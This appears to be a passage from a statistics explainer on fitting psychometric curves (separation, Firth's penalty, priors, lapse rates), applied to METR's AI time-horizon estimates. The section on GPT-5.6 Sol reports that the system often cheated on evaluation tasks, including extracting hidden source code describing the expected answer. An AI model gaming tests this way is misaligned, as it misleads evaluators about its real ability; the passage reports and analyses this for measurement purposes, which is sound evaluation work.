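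Uneven spacing is a milder problem, because it distorts the size of differences but not their order. Suppose a test has 30 trials at level 1 and five at each of levels 2 to 5, and every subject's curve has a slope of 2.09. A subject whose threshold rises from 1 to 2 gains about 14 passes, while one whose threshold rises from 3 to 4 gains about five. The first improvement looks almost three times as large in the pass count, even though both are a one-level rise in the fitted threshold. Using the threshold is therefore an advantage if the steps on the difficulty scale are equal.

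A fitted curve can also give an 80% threshold and predict results at a new level, which a pass count can't, but both answers depend heavily on the slope. At level 6, which neither subject attempted, the separate curves predict pass rates of 0.3% for A and 33% for B, while the common slope predicts 10% for both. Ten trials at that level would be a useful test for B, because the probability of B failing all ten is about 2% under its own curve and 35% under the common slope.

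## Records with all passes, all failures or no trend

Some records don't contain enough information to determine a threshold, but fitting software may return a number for them anyway. Subjects C, D and E take the same test as A, with ten trials at each level.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's passes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| D's passes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
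| E's passes | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 30 |

C passes everything, D passes everything up to level 3 and nothing above it, and E's results have almost no relation to difficulty.

### Passing or failing everything

Maximum likelihood gives C an infinite threshold. If the slope is fixed at A's value of 2.09, the likelihood of C's record is the product of fifty pass probabilities, and raising the threshold raises all fifty.

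| C's threshold | Likelihood of fifty passes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 7 | 84% |
| 8 | 98% |
| 10 | 99.97% |

When a subject passes everything, a higher threshold always fits slightly better, so there is no best one. The earlier proof gives the same result, because a logistic curve stays below 100% at every level and therefore always predicts fewer than fifty passes. For a subject who fails everything, the threshold goes to minus infinity. On METR's scale, where the level is the logarithm of task length, this is a time horizon of zero.

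Newton's method never converges for a record like C's. After the first few steps, each step raises the estimated threshold by about 1/β, or 0.48 levels, until the program reaches its iteration limit or the likelihood stops changing noticeably, so the reported threshold depends on the stopping rule. The usual warning sign is a very large standard error, which is 3.3 levels if the program stops at a threshold of 8 and 26 levels if it stops at 10.

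C's estimate can be infinite even if C is not extraordinarily able. With the same slope, a subject who passes 49 of the 50 trials gets a threshold of 6.13, and a subject whose true threshold is 6.13 passes all 50 about 36% of the time.

The Spearman-Kärber formula, 0.5 plus a tenth of the number of passes, gives C a threshold of 5.5 with a standard error of zero, but both figures depend on the assumption that C would fail every task at level 6.

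### What ten passes prove

The raw proportions give a bound instead. If C's true pass rate at level 5 is p, the probability of ten passes in ten independent trials is p¹⁰. A one-sided 95% bound excludes every p for which this probability is below 5%. Solving p¹⁰ = 0.05 gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/10), or about 74%, on C's pass rate at level 5. By the same argument, if a subject fails all ten trials at level 1, the upper bound on their pass rate at that level is about 26%.

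The "rule of three" is a quick approximation to this bound. If an event never happens in n trials, the upper bound q on its probability satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − q) = −3.00, and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, so q is about 3/n. The rule gives 30% for ten trials, where the exact bound is 26%, and 3% for a hundred trials, where the exact bound is 2.95%. The same rule applies to rare behaviours that never appear in a test.

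A bound on the pass rate at a level also gives a bound on the threshold, because pass rates fall with difficulty. Five straight passes at level 5 put the 50% threshold above that level, since a subject with a 50% pass rate would pass all five only 3% of the time. Putting the 80% threshold above level 5 requires 14 straight passes, and the 99% threshold requires 299. C's ten passes therefore put the 50% threshold above level 5, but not the 80% threshold.

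An analyst who assumes a slope can use all fifty trials and get a higher bound. C's 50% threshold is above 5.6 if the slope is 2.09, or above 7.2 if it is 0.80, but C's record can't show which slope is right.

METR gives a similar number for AI systems, estimating that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with scoring errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

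Extra attempts at the same few tasks would not be enough. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed every attempt at another third. If C's ten passes at level 5 were five attempts at each of two such tasks, they would count as only two trials, and the bound would fall from 74% to 22% (the square root of 0.05).

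### A clean break between passes and failures

D's record contains both passes and failures but still has no best curve. With the threshold at 3.5, the likelihood of the record is 0.07% for a slope of 2, 20% for a slope of 5, 87% for a slope of 10 and 99.9% for a slope of 20. The likelihood keeps rising as the slope increases towards infinity and the curve approaches a vertical step. Steps at 3.1 and 3.9 both fit D's results perfectly, so the fit can't determine where between levels 3 and 4 the threshold lies.

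Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, gave the general condition. They called a record like D's completely separated, because a dividing line on the difficulty scale puts every pass on one side and every failure on the other. C's record is also completely separated, because the line can go anywhere above level 5. In quasi-complete separation, the level on the line has both passes and failures, as in a record of 10, 10, 6, 0 and 0. The slope is again infinite, but the threshold is level 3 whichever success rate defines it.

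Finite estimates exist only if the results overlap. For a falling curve with one measure of difficulty, results overlap when the subject failed a trial at an easier level than one they passed. Subject A's record overlaps because A failed once at level 2 and passed twice at level 4. Changing just those three results would produce the quasi-complete record above.

Separation is common in short tests and is weak evidence of a steep curve. A subject with A's slope and a true threshold of 3.5 would produce D's pattern about half the time with one trial per level, but about once in a thousand tests with ten trials per level.

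For D, interpolation and Spearman-Kärber both give 3.5, the middle of the gap, and Spearman-Kärber again gives a standard error of zero. Reporting that the 50% threshold is between 3 and 4 is more accurate. Ten trials at level 3.5 would help much more than another ten at any existing level.

### Firth's penalty

Firth (1993), in *Bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates*, proposed a penalty that also keeps estimates finite when the results are separated. Instead of log L, the analyst maximises

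log L(θ) + ½ · log det I(θ)

θ is the curve's parameters, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely such a test would determine them. A curve that predicts every result with near certainty has almost no Fisher information, so the second term falls towards minus infinity and keeps the parameter estimates finite. Firth designed the penalty to reduce bias in small samples, and Heinze and Schemper (2002) later recommended it for separation.

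In the simplest case, where only a single pass rate is estimated, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a pass and half a failure to the data. Ten passes in ten trials then give an estimate of 10.5/11, or 95.5%. For D, the penalised fit has a threshold of 3.50 and a slope of about 6, which puts the 80% threshold at 3.27.

Firth's penalty is mathematically the Jeffreys prior. It depends on the levels and number of trials in the test and uses no knowledge of how subjects usually perform. The other assumptions remain, including the logistic shape and the independence of the trials. D's 3.50 is therefore a reasonable convention for choosing a point in the gap, but the trials can't distinguish it from 3.3 or 3.7.

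The remedy is less useful for C. If the slope is free, the penalised curve is a flat line at 98%, so it has no 50% threshold. Fixing the slope gives a threshold of 6.5 if the slope is 2.09 and 9.5 if it is 0.80.

Until March 2026, METR's curves accidentally included a penalty on steep slopes. METR found that it made every curve slightly shallower, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest systems and lowered those of the weakest. Removing it cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty would not have kept the horizon finite for a system that passed every trial, because it applied only to the slope.

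### Results that hardly depend on difficulty

E passes 60% of the trials overall, and the fitted logistic curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.04. It doesn't fall to 50% until level 12.7. If E's results at levels 3 and 4 were swapped, giving 6, 6, 5, 7 and 6, the curve would rise slightly with difficulty and cross 50% at level −6.7. The difference between the two records could easily be chance, but their thresholds are 19 levels apart.

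Firth's penalty doesn't help, since it puts E's threshold at about 13. Spearman-Kärber gives a normal-looking 3.5, with a standard error of 0.34, but that figure depends on assuming that E would pass everything at level 0 and fail everything at level 6. The method places nearly all of E's limits in the two untested gaps next to those levels.

The analyst should test for a trend before reporting a threshold. The likelihood-ratio test fits a sloping curve and a flat line to the same record and doubles the difference between their log-likelihoods. If difficulty has no effect, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

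| Subject | Likelihood-ratio statistic | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | Below 0.000001 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.84 |

With few trials, a permutation test avoids the large-sample approximation. The analyst shuffles the fifty pass/fail results among the levels many times and counts how often the shuffled record falls at least as steeply as the real one. For B, this happens in about one in ten shuffles.

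The usual interval for a threshold can be too narrow when the slope could be zero, as it could for B. B's fitted 50% threshold was 3.58, and the standard approximation gives an interval of about 1.5 to 5.7. A threshold is a ratio with the slope in the denominator, and Fieller's method, which gives intervals for ratios, allows for a denominator of zero. Its 95% interval for B's 50% threshold runs from minus infinity to plus infinity.

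Failing to find a significant trend doesn't prove that difficulty has no effect, because the record may have too few trials or cover too narrow a range of difficulty. A subject who guesses on every trial of a two-choice test also produces a flat record, near 50%. In either case the overall pass rate is still meaningful. E's pass rate is 60%, with a Wilson interval of 46% to 72%.

Sometimes a record shows no trend because the difficulty scale doesn't track what is hard for AI systems. METR mentions SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI system's success rate. A threshold in dollars would be meaningless there, even though price should be a decent proxy for engineers' hours. Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon only for systems whose success rate strictly falls as tasks get longer. They also found that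 in METR's own data, difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a few changed results could move a horizon in that range a long way.

### What happens when analysts drop extreme subjects

Dropping subjects without a finite threshold biases the group average, because those subjects are usually the strongest or the weakest. Suppose four subjects have thresholds of 2, 3, 4 and 5.4. After training, each improves by half a level, and the strongest now passes everything. If the analyst drops that subject's record, the remaining thresholds are 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the group average falls from 3.6 to 3.5 even though every subject improved.

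Recording the strongest subject's threshold as a bound, above 5, avoids this and gives a new average of at least 3.9. The median doesn't depend on how far above 5 that threshold is. It rises from 3.5 to 4.0, which matches the true improvement, and it stays exact as long as fewer than half of the subjects pass everything.

To estimate the average itself, the analyst can treat the bound as a censored value, meaning a value known only to be above some limit. If thresholds across subjects follow a distribution with density f and cumulative distribution F, the likelihood is

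L = Π f(yᵢ) · Π [1 − F(cⱼ)]

The first product covers subjects with an estimate yᵢ, and the second covers subjects known only to be above a limit cⱼ. With a normal distribution, the estimated average for the four trained subjects is 4.05, close to the true 4.1. With only four subjects, the close match is partly luck. The method also relies on an assumption about the distribution above the ceiling, where there are no measurements.

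The same problem affects METR's measured task lengths, which include only people's successful attempts. If someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, and METR acknowledges that counting failures this way would increase its task lengths. METR left failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and in those cases the time they spent is little evidence of how long the task takes.

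In a LessWrong reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. So dropping the failures appears to matter for a claim that a system can do eight-hour tasks, but much less for estimates of the rate of progress.

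### METR's ceiling

By early 2026, the strongest AI systems were approaching the limit of what METR's test could measure. The test had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provided little evidence of the task length at which a very capable system's success rate falls to 50%. In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

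"At least 16 hours" means that the best estimate was above the range in which METR trusts its tasks. It isn't a statistical lower bound. The interval starts at 8.5 hours, so a true horizon of 10 hours is compatible with the results. Treating the figure as exactly 16 hours when fitting a trend line could understate recent progress, and a censored value would be more appropriate. The chart also can't show which of two systems has the longer horizon if both estimates are above 16 hours.

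The bootstrap becomes unstable near a ceiling because the estimate depends on a few failures. If a resample omits most of the long tasks that a system failed, almost all the remaining results are passes and the estimated horizon rises sharply. Local regression has a similar problem. When METR added noise to its task lengths, some of the refitted curves for Claude Opus 4.6 never fell to 50%. METR reported no noise-corrected 50% horizon for that method, which was better than averaging only the curves that reached 50%.

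### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, raised a further problem because it often cheated. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public system it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
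|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as passes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts assumes that the system would have done as well on those trials as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. If it cheated mainly when honest work was failing, discarding removes mostly failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. Discarding also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

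Counting cheating as failure is the more cautious way to measure honest ability, but it probably gives an underestimate, since the system might have solved some of those tasks legitimately. The 11.3-hour figure is therefore most useful as a rough lower estimate, though its interval extends down to 5 hours.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Its conclusion that the system was not significantly beyond the state of the art may well be right, but it rested mostly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities rather than on the test.

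### Longer tasks

Harder tasks are the most direct remedy for a ceiling. METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks and focused on difficult, long tasks relevant to AI research (METR, 2026). In November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original collection.

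*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is beyond the 30-hour limit of the earlier collection. But the estimated lengths of the new tasks may be rough. When METR checked its earlier estimates against measured times, only about 80% were within a factor of four. If the same holds for the new tasks, one estimated at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160.

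The update also includes a record with no passes. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. How much this proves depends on the number of designs. Zero successes in 20 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%, while zero in 100 would put the rate below about 3%.

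## When the prior decides the answer

Subject C passed all ten trials at each of levels 1 to 5. Maximum likelihood gives C an infinite threshold, but a Bayesian fit with a proper prior always gives a finite one. Suppose the analyst fixes the slope at 2 and gives the threshold a normal prior with mean 3 and standard deviation τ. The most probable threshold α, called the posterior mode, then satisfies

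20 · Σ [1 − ψ(x)] = (α − 3) / τ²

The left side is how fast the log-likelihood rises as the threshold increases, and the right side is how fast the log of the prior falls. The two sides are equal at a different threshold for each τ.

| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mode | Posterior mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.97 | 6.1 | 5.3 to 7.0 |
| 3 | 6.97 | 7.8 | 5.9 to 11.2 |
| 10 | 8.06 | 13.3 | 6.5 to 27 |

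Every row uses the same fifty passes. They make thresholds below about 5.5 implausible, but they are almost as likely under a threshold of 8 as under a threshold of 20, so the prior almost entirely determines the upper end of each interval. With the widest prior, the mode and the mean are also five levels apart, so the choice between them matters as much as the choice of prior.

A completely flat prior doesn't help, because the likelihood doesn't fall back down at high thresholds. The area under the posterior is therefore infinite, and no mean or interval exists.

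Subject A's record, with passes and failures on both sides of the threshold, is much less sensitive to the prior. Widening the prior from 1 to 10 moves A's estimate from 3.19 to 3.20. Moving the centre of the narrow prior from 3 to 6 raises A's estimate by 0.15 and C's by 0.75.

### Why use a prior at all?

Defenders of priors can reply that every method relies on assumptions about a record like C's, and that a prior at least makes them explicit. When a maximum-likelihood program returns a finite threshold for C, the number depends on when the program stopped searching, which few readers would think to ask about.

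Fixed parameters are strong assumptions too. An analyst who sets the lapse rate to zero rules out even a lapse rate of 1%, whatever the data show. Treutwein and Strasburger add that experimenters often can't justify the slope they fix and don't check how well such defaults hold. A wrong value can bias the threshold estimate by an unknown amount.

Limits on a parameter can also decide the answer. Schütt and colleagues compared psignifit 4 with its predecessor on the 489 real contrast records that both programs could fit. In 63 of them, the estimated thresholds or widths differed by more than 20%, and the different priors explained all of these cases:

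- In 45 records, the subject seemed to lapse much more than 5% of the time. The older program allowed at most 5%, so it fitted a shallower curve instead.
- Nine records had only two to four blocks of trials. The older program often fitted a vertical step between two blocks, which the newer program's prior on the width prevented.
- Nine records had shallow curves and no trials at the easy end. With no evidence about lapses, the older program chose a rate of 5% and the newer one chose zero.

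Schütt and colleagues preferred the newer program's fits after inspecting them. Their judgement is reasonable, particularly for the 45 records with many lapses, but nobody knows these subjects' true thresholds.

The documentation for an earlier version of psignifit points out that if the analyst allows any lapse rate up to 10%, a rate of 9.9% is perfectly acceptable and one of 10.1% is impossible. It suggests replacing this hard limit with a Beta(2, 20) prior, which makes rates near 5% most plausible but rules nothing out. It compares this prior to having seen one lapse in 20 trials, which is right if the analyst started from a uniform prior. Another page of the psignifit documentation compares the same prior to 50 trials with 5% lapses, which would make it more than twice as strong, so even people who write this software can misjudge how much a prior assumes.

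### Priors based on the tested levels

Thresholds may be in minutes, decibels or per cent contrast, so no fixed default prior would suit every experiment. Psignifit 4 and the Palamedes Toolbox therefore build their default priors from the levels tested, on the assumption that experimenters choose levels around the threshold they expect.

Psignifit 4's prior makes every threshold within the tested range equally plausible. It falls smoothly outside that range and reaches zero half the range's width beyond each end. For a test with levels 1 to 5, it reaches zero at −1 and 7, so C's threshold can't exceed 7. With the slope fixed at 2, the posterior mode is 6.17.

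The Palamedes toolbox's version, "guided priors", dates from June 2025, according to its *What's new?* page. It leaves out the lowest and highest levels, takes the mean and standard deviation of the rest, and multiplies the standard deviation by four. Levels 2, 3 and 4 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so the threshold gets a normal prior with mean 3 and standard deviation 3.27. C's posterior mode is then 7.05. Both programs are widely used, and their estimates of C's threshold differ by almost a full level even though their priors are based on the same five levels.

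The priors on the slope differ even more. Psignifit 4 puts its prior on the width of the curve, the distance between the levels where F equals 5% and 95%. On this test the prior allows widths from 1 to 12, or slopes from about 0.5 to 5.9 for a logistic curve. Subject B's maximum-likelihood slope was 0.29, so psignifit would have to fit B a steeper curve than maximum likelihood does. Palamedes puts a normal prior on the base-10 logarithm of the slope, with a standard deviation of 1.5. One standard deviation changes the slope by a factor of about 32, so B's slope is well within the prior's range.

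These defaults are less suitable when the tested levels miss the range where performance changes, as C's did. Schütt and colleagues tell users to enter a range by hand in such cases, and to reassess the priors for adaptive tests, which often cover a narrow range. An adaptive test also chooses its levels from the subject's earlier answers, so a prior based on those levels uses some of the data twice. When many AI systems are given the same fixed set of tasks, the levels are weak evidence of what anyone expected of a particular system.

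The default priors can noticeably affect estimates even in ordinary experiments. Schütt and colleagues report the posterior mode because the posterior mean and median of the width were often strongly biased with fewer than 200 to 300 trials, where the prior had too much influence.

### Choosing a prior by simulation

Schütt and colleagues had little prior knowledge about overdispersion, the extra variation between blocks that psignifit 4 measures with the parameter η. So they tested priors of different strengths on simulated observers with no, moderate (η = 0.2) or strong (η = 0.5) overdispersion, and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true values.

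The default prior on η is Beta(1, 10), which gives η an 11% chance of exceeding 0.2 and only a 0.1% chance of exceeding 0.5. This is why coverage was low for the observer with strong overdispersion. A uniform prior fixed the undercoverage but made the intervals much too wide for observers with no overdispersion. No prior was best for all three observers, so the choice depends on which kinds of observer are common. The low values of η in the real records support the default for trained observers in contrast experiments.

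The prior was chosen partly using the same three observers, so their coverage figures are not a fully independent test. Schütt and colleagues also simulated observers whose thresholds drifted, or whose answers depended on the previous trial. Coverage of the threshold intervals for these observers ranged from 75% to 98%, and was worst for the drifting observer. The default still did better than a fit that ignored overdispersion.

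### Borrowing from an earlier study

An informative prior can come from earlier data. *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* (Mezzetti and colleagues, 2023) uses a "power prior", which lets the analyst decide how much an earlier study should count:

prior for the new study ∝ L(θ | old data)^a₀ · π₀(θ)

Here θ is the set of parameters and π₀ is the prior before the earlier study. The weight a₀ sets how much each old trial counts relative to a new one, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (equal weight). At a₀ = 0.5, a hundred old trials count as much as fifty new ones.

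Suppose an earlier test put A's threshold at 2.5 with a standard error of 0.25, and the new test puts it at 3.20 with a standard error of 0.22. The combined estimate is about 2.9 if a₀, the weight on the old results, is 1, about 3.0 if it is 0.5, and about 3.1 if it is 0.25. If A has improved since the first test, the old results should get little weight, but we can't use the formula to determine whether the higher estimate reflects improvement or chance.

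Mezzetti and colleagues describe two ways to set the weight, a₀. The analyst can give it a prior and estimate it, which takes much more computation, or fix it and repeat the analysis with other values. They applied the method to two experiments on how people judge speed by touch. With data from the first experiment alone, non-informative priors gave nearly the same results as a non-Bayesian hierarchical model, as one would expect given 560 trials from each of the nine people.

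### A lapse rate the trials can't measure

The data may not outweigh the prior even when there are many trials. Palamedes' *Oh, that pesky lapse rate* demonstrates this with a simulated two-choice experiment of 3,000 trials, 600 at each of five levels. The observer never lapsed and had a true threshold of 0, where F equals one half. Even at the easiest level, the true chance of a correct answer was only about 87%, so either lapses or task difficulty could explain the failures there.

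The lapse rate was a free parameter in the fit, with a Beta(1, 10) prior. The most probable combination of parameters had a lapse rate of 6.6% and a threshold of −0.29. Taking the most probable value of each parameter separately gave a lapse rate of 10% and a threshold of −0.37, and the resulting curve fitted the data visibly worse. After 3,000 trials, the posterior for the lapse rate was only slightly narrower than the prior.

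Many combinations of threshold, slope and lapse rate produce almost the same curve over the tested levels and differ only outside them. The experiment could therefore precisely locate the level that gives 75% correct answers, but not the level where F equals one half. Fixing the lapse rate would make the threshold estimate look precise, but that precision would come from the assumed lapse rate.

Very easy trials solve the problem, because almost any failure on them must be a lapse. If the observer had passed 100 out of 100, the average lapse rate would have fallen from 9% under the Beta(1, 10) prior to 0.9%. Sharing a lapse rate across conditions or observers also helps, but Palamedes still advises including some very easy trials.

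### METR's penalty on steep slopes

The accidental penalty on steep slopes that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 acted as a prior. Instead of the weighted log-likelihood alone, METR's software had maximised

C · Σ w · [S · log p + (1 − S) · log(1 − p)] − β²

with C = 10. The last term is the penalty, and a larger C makes it weaker. A normal prior on β with mean zero would add the same kind of term to the log-likelihood, so METR was in effect using a prior centred on a slope of zero. A system with a slope of zero would be as likely to pass a 20-hour task as a one-second task, which nobody believed.

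The value C = 10 doesn't determine the strength of this prior by itself, because the strength also depends on the scale of the weights w. Doubling every weight would leave an unpenalised fit unchanged, but here it would halve the relative effect of the penalty. METR doesn't specify whether the software rescaled the weights, for example to add up to one.

The direction of the error depends on whether the system passes or fails most of its tasks. The penalty involves only the slope, so the fitted curve must still predict the observed (weighted) number of passes. If a system passes most of its tasks, a shallower curve lowers the predicted pass rate on easy tasks, and the 50% point has to move towards harder tasks to make up the difference. If it fails most of them, a shallower curve predicts too many passes on hard tasks, so the 50% point has to move towards easier ones.

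The table shows this for three subjects on the five-level test, with β² subtracted from the ordinary log-likelihood. The strength of this penalty is only illustrative.

| Passes at levels 1 to 5 | 50% threshold, no penalty | 50% threshold, penalty | 80% threshold, no penalty | 80% threshold, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 (weak) | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.19 | −1.16 |
| 10, 9, 6, 2, 0 (subject A) | 3.20 | 3.21 | 2.54 | 2.27 |
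| 10, 10, 10, 9, 6 (strong) | 5.17 | 5.83 | 4.52 | 4.50 |

The 80% thresholds all fall because a shallower curve puts them further below the 50% thresholds. For the strong subject, a rise in the 50% threshold cancels nearly all of this drop. The weak subject's 50% threshold falls too, which lowers its 80% threshold further. METR found the same pattern in its own results, and the effect on 80% horizons was larger for earlier systems.

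The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent systems most, by up to 20%, because they passed most of METR's tasks and so had few failures on long tasks to constrain the upper end of the curve. A 20% cut means the old figure was 25% too high. If horizons double every four months, the difference is less than six weeks of progress, and it is much smaller than the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. But the error was systematic, and METR's bootstrap intervals couldn't reveal it because every refit included the same penalty.

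The penalty probably also made progress look slightly too fast, because it pushed the estimates for strong and weak systems apart. In January, before the fix, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days for systems released since 2023. A 25% error in the newest horizons would change that doubling time by only a few per cent, since horizons had doubled about eight times over the period.

METR's code still contains the penalty, but C is set to 100,000, so the effect is negligible. METR notes that pulling slopes towards zero wasn't well justified, though pulling them towards their average could make sense.

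### Comparing groups after shrinkage

Shrinkage can distort comparisons between groups even when every subject has the same prior. In partial pooling, each estimate keeps a share w of its distance from the common mean, and w is larger for subjects with more trials.

Suppose two groups have average thresholds of 2 and 4, and the analyst pulls every estimate halfway towards a common mean of 3 (w = 0.5). The averages become 2.5 and 3.5, so the difference is half its true size. An ordinary t-test would give the same p-value on the pooled estimates as on the unpooled ones, because the scatter within each group also halves. But anyone who reads the difference in levels will think the groups are closer than they are.

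A prior placed directly on the difference can also keep a test from detecting it. According to Palamedes, its default prior for a difference between conditions is centred on zero, which favours the hypothesis of no effect. That prior is very wide, so it seldom affects the result, but a narrow one can. Suppose the measured difference is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3, which gives a 95% interval of 0.01 to 1.19. A normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 halves the estimate to 0.3 and changes the interval to −0.12 to 0.72, which includes zero.

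Shrinkage can also create a difference between groups if subjects in one do fewer trials. For example, two groups might both have true thresholds that average 3.2. We shrink every subject's estimate towards 2.5, the mean of the earlier subjects, whose thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.5. Subjects in one group do fifty trials each, with a standard error of 0.22 as for A, and subjects in the other do ten.

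| Trials per subject | Standard error | w | Average pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 3.09 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 2.86 |

The gap of 0.23 comes entirely from the number of trials. If each group had fifty subjects, and thresholds varied as much within each group as they did among the earlier subjects, the gap would be nearly three standard errors and would pass a conventional significance test.

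Palamedes applies the same prior to all subjects and conditions so that differences in the posteriors reflect differences in behaviour, not in the priors. This is good practice, but a shared prior can still create differences between posteriors because it has more influence on subjects with fewer trials. If the group with fewer trials is the one tested on a new drug or a new AI system, the analyst could mistake a difference caused by the prior for an effect of the drug or system.

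The remedy is to estimate the group difference inside the hierarchical model, giving each group its own mean with a wide prior. The model then pulls each subject's estimate towards the average for their own group. If the analyst has only separate estimates, comparing those while accounting for their standard errors is safer than running a test on pooled estimates.

### Checks a reader can ask for

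Prior predictive curves show the pass rates a prior implies before any data arrive. The analyst draws thresholds and slopes from the prior, plots the resulting curves and checks whether real subjects could behave that way. On the five-level test, Palamedes' slope prior is centred at about 2.0, close to A's slope. But roughly half the slopes drawn from it would be more than ten times that value or less than a tenth of it, and most of these extreme curves would look like vertical steps or nearly flat lines. A vague prior on the slope can therefore imply strong and rather strange predictions about pass rates. This hardly matters with A's fifty trials, but it could for a subject with only five.

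Refitting under a wider prior shows whether the data or the prior determines the estimate. If the estimate moves by much less than its standard error, as A's does, the prior is harmless. If it keeps moving as the prior widens, as C's does, a bound is better than a point estimate, such as a threshold above 5.6 for a slope of about 2. The same check works for penalties. Refitting METR's curves with a much weaker penalty (a much larger C) would have revealed the error, because the horizons of the strongest systems would have dropped. For a power prior, the analyst can vary a₀.

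Plotting the prior and posterior together shows which parameters the trials measured. In psignifit's worked example, the prior means were 0 for the threshold, 3 for the width and 9% for the lapse rate, and the posterior means were 0.06, 0.10 and 1.1%. The data clearly changed the estimates of the width and lapse rate. The threshold's mean barely moved, so for that parameter the reader has to compare the spread of the prior with that of the posterior. The same plot for the 3,000-trial experiment would show two nearly identical curves for the lapse rate, a sign that more trials at the same levels would be wasted.

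## When the curve has the wrong shape

A logistic curve with no lapse rate assigns almost zero probability to failure on a very easy task, so a single such failure can change the whole fit. The strong subject in the penalty example passed 10, 10, 10, 9 and 6 trials at levels 1 to 5. A lapse such as a blink could have turned one of the ten passes at level 1 into a failure.

| Record and fit | Slope | 50% threshold | 80% threshold |
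|---|---|---|---|
| Original record, no lapse rate | 2.13 | 5.17 | 4.52 |
| One failure at level 1, no lapse rate | 0.81 | 6.02 | 4.31 |
| One failure at level 1, lapse rate free | 2.5 | 5.16 | 4.55 |

Under the original curve, the chance of failing a level 1 trial is about 1 in 7,000. Flattening the curve makes the failure more likely but, as with METR's slope penalty, also raises a strong subject's 50% threshold. Here the threshold rises by almost a full level even though the subject performed worse. If the lapse rate can vary between 0 and 6%, the fitted value is about 3.5% and the thresholds return almost to their original values.

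### How large the bias gets

Wichmann and Hill (2001) gave a similar example with a two-choice task and six blocks of about 50 trials. One wrong answer at the strongest stimulus, on the last trial, cut the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. When the lapse rate was also fitted, the slope was 1.062.

They then simulated thousands of experiments with lapse rates from 0 to 5%, between 120 and 960 trials, and seven ways of spacing the six stimulus levels. When the fit fixed the lapse rate at zero, the median threshold estimate was wrong by up to about 8% of the stimulus range, and the median slope was up to 30% too low. The bias was largest in experiments with trials at very easy levels. Running more trials narrowed the spread of estimates around the wrong value without reducing the bias, so the true value often fell outside the 95% interval.

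Wichmann and Hill fitted the lapse rate but confined it to between 0 and 6%. This roughly halved the largest threshold bias, to 4% of the range, and with 480 or more trials the estimates were essentially unbiased. Fixing the lapse rate at a small value such as 2% worked only if the true rate was within about one percentage point of it. The fitted lapse rates were poor estimates because lapses are rare, but Wichmann and Hill wanted the parameter only to keep lapses from biasing the threshold and slope estimates.

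Nicolaas Prins tried to reproduce these results in 2012 and couldn't. He found systematic biases in both thresholds and slopes even when the lapse rate was free to vary. The Palamedes Toolbox documentation cites his paper to explain the problem in its 3,000-trial example, which had no very easy trials. Very easy trials are also where a lapse most distorts a fit that has no lapse rate.

### Failures on METR's short tasks

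METR's standard curve has no lapse rate, although AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. To test the effect, METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success in Claude Opus 4.6's results. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

This is the blink example on a larger scale. Judging from METR's figures, the slope rose from about 0.6 to over 0.9. The shallower curve predicts that the system fails about 4% of four-minute tasks, compared with about 1% for the steeper one. The original fit had to be shallow to accommodate failures on short tasks, and because METR had no tasks over 30 hours, the data did little to limit how far the curve extended toward longer tasks. Opus 4.6 was the only system METR tested whose 50% horizon fell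 substantially after the change, probably because it was closest to the limit of the test.

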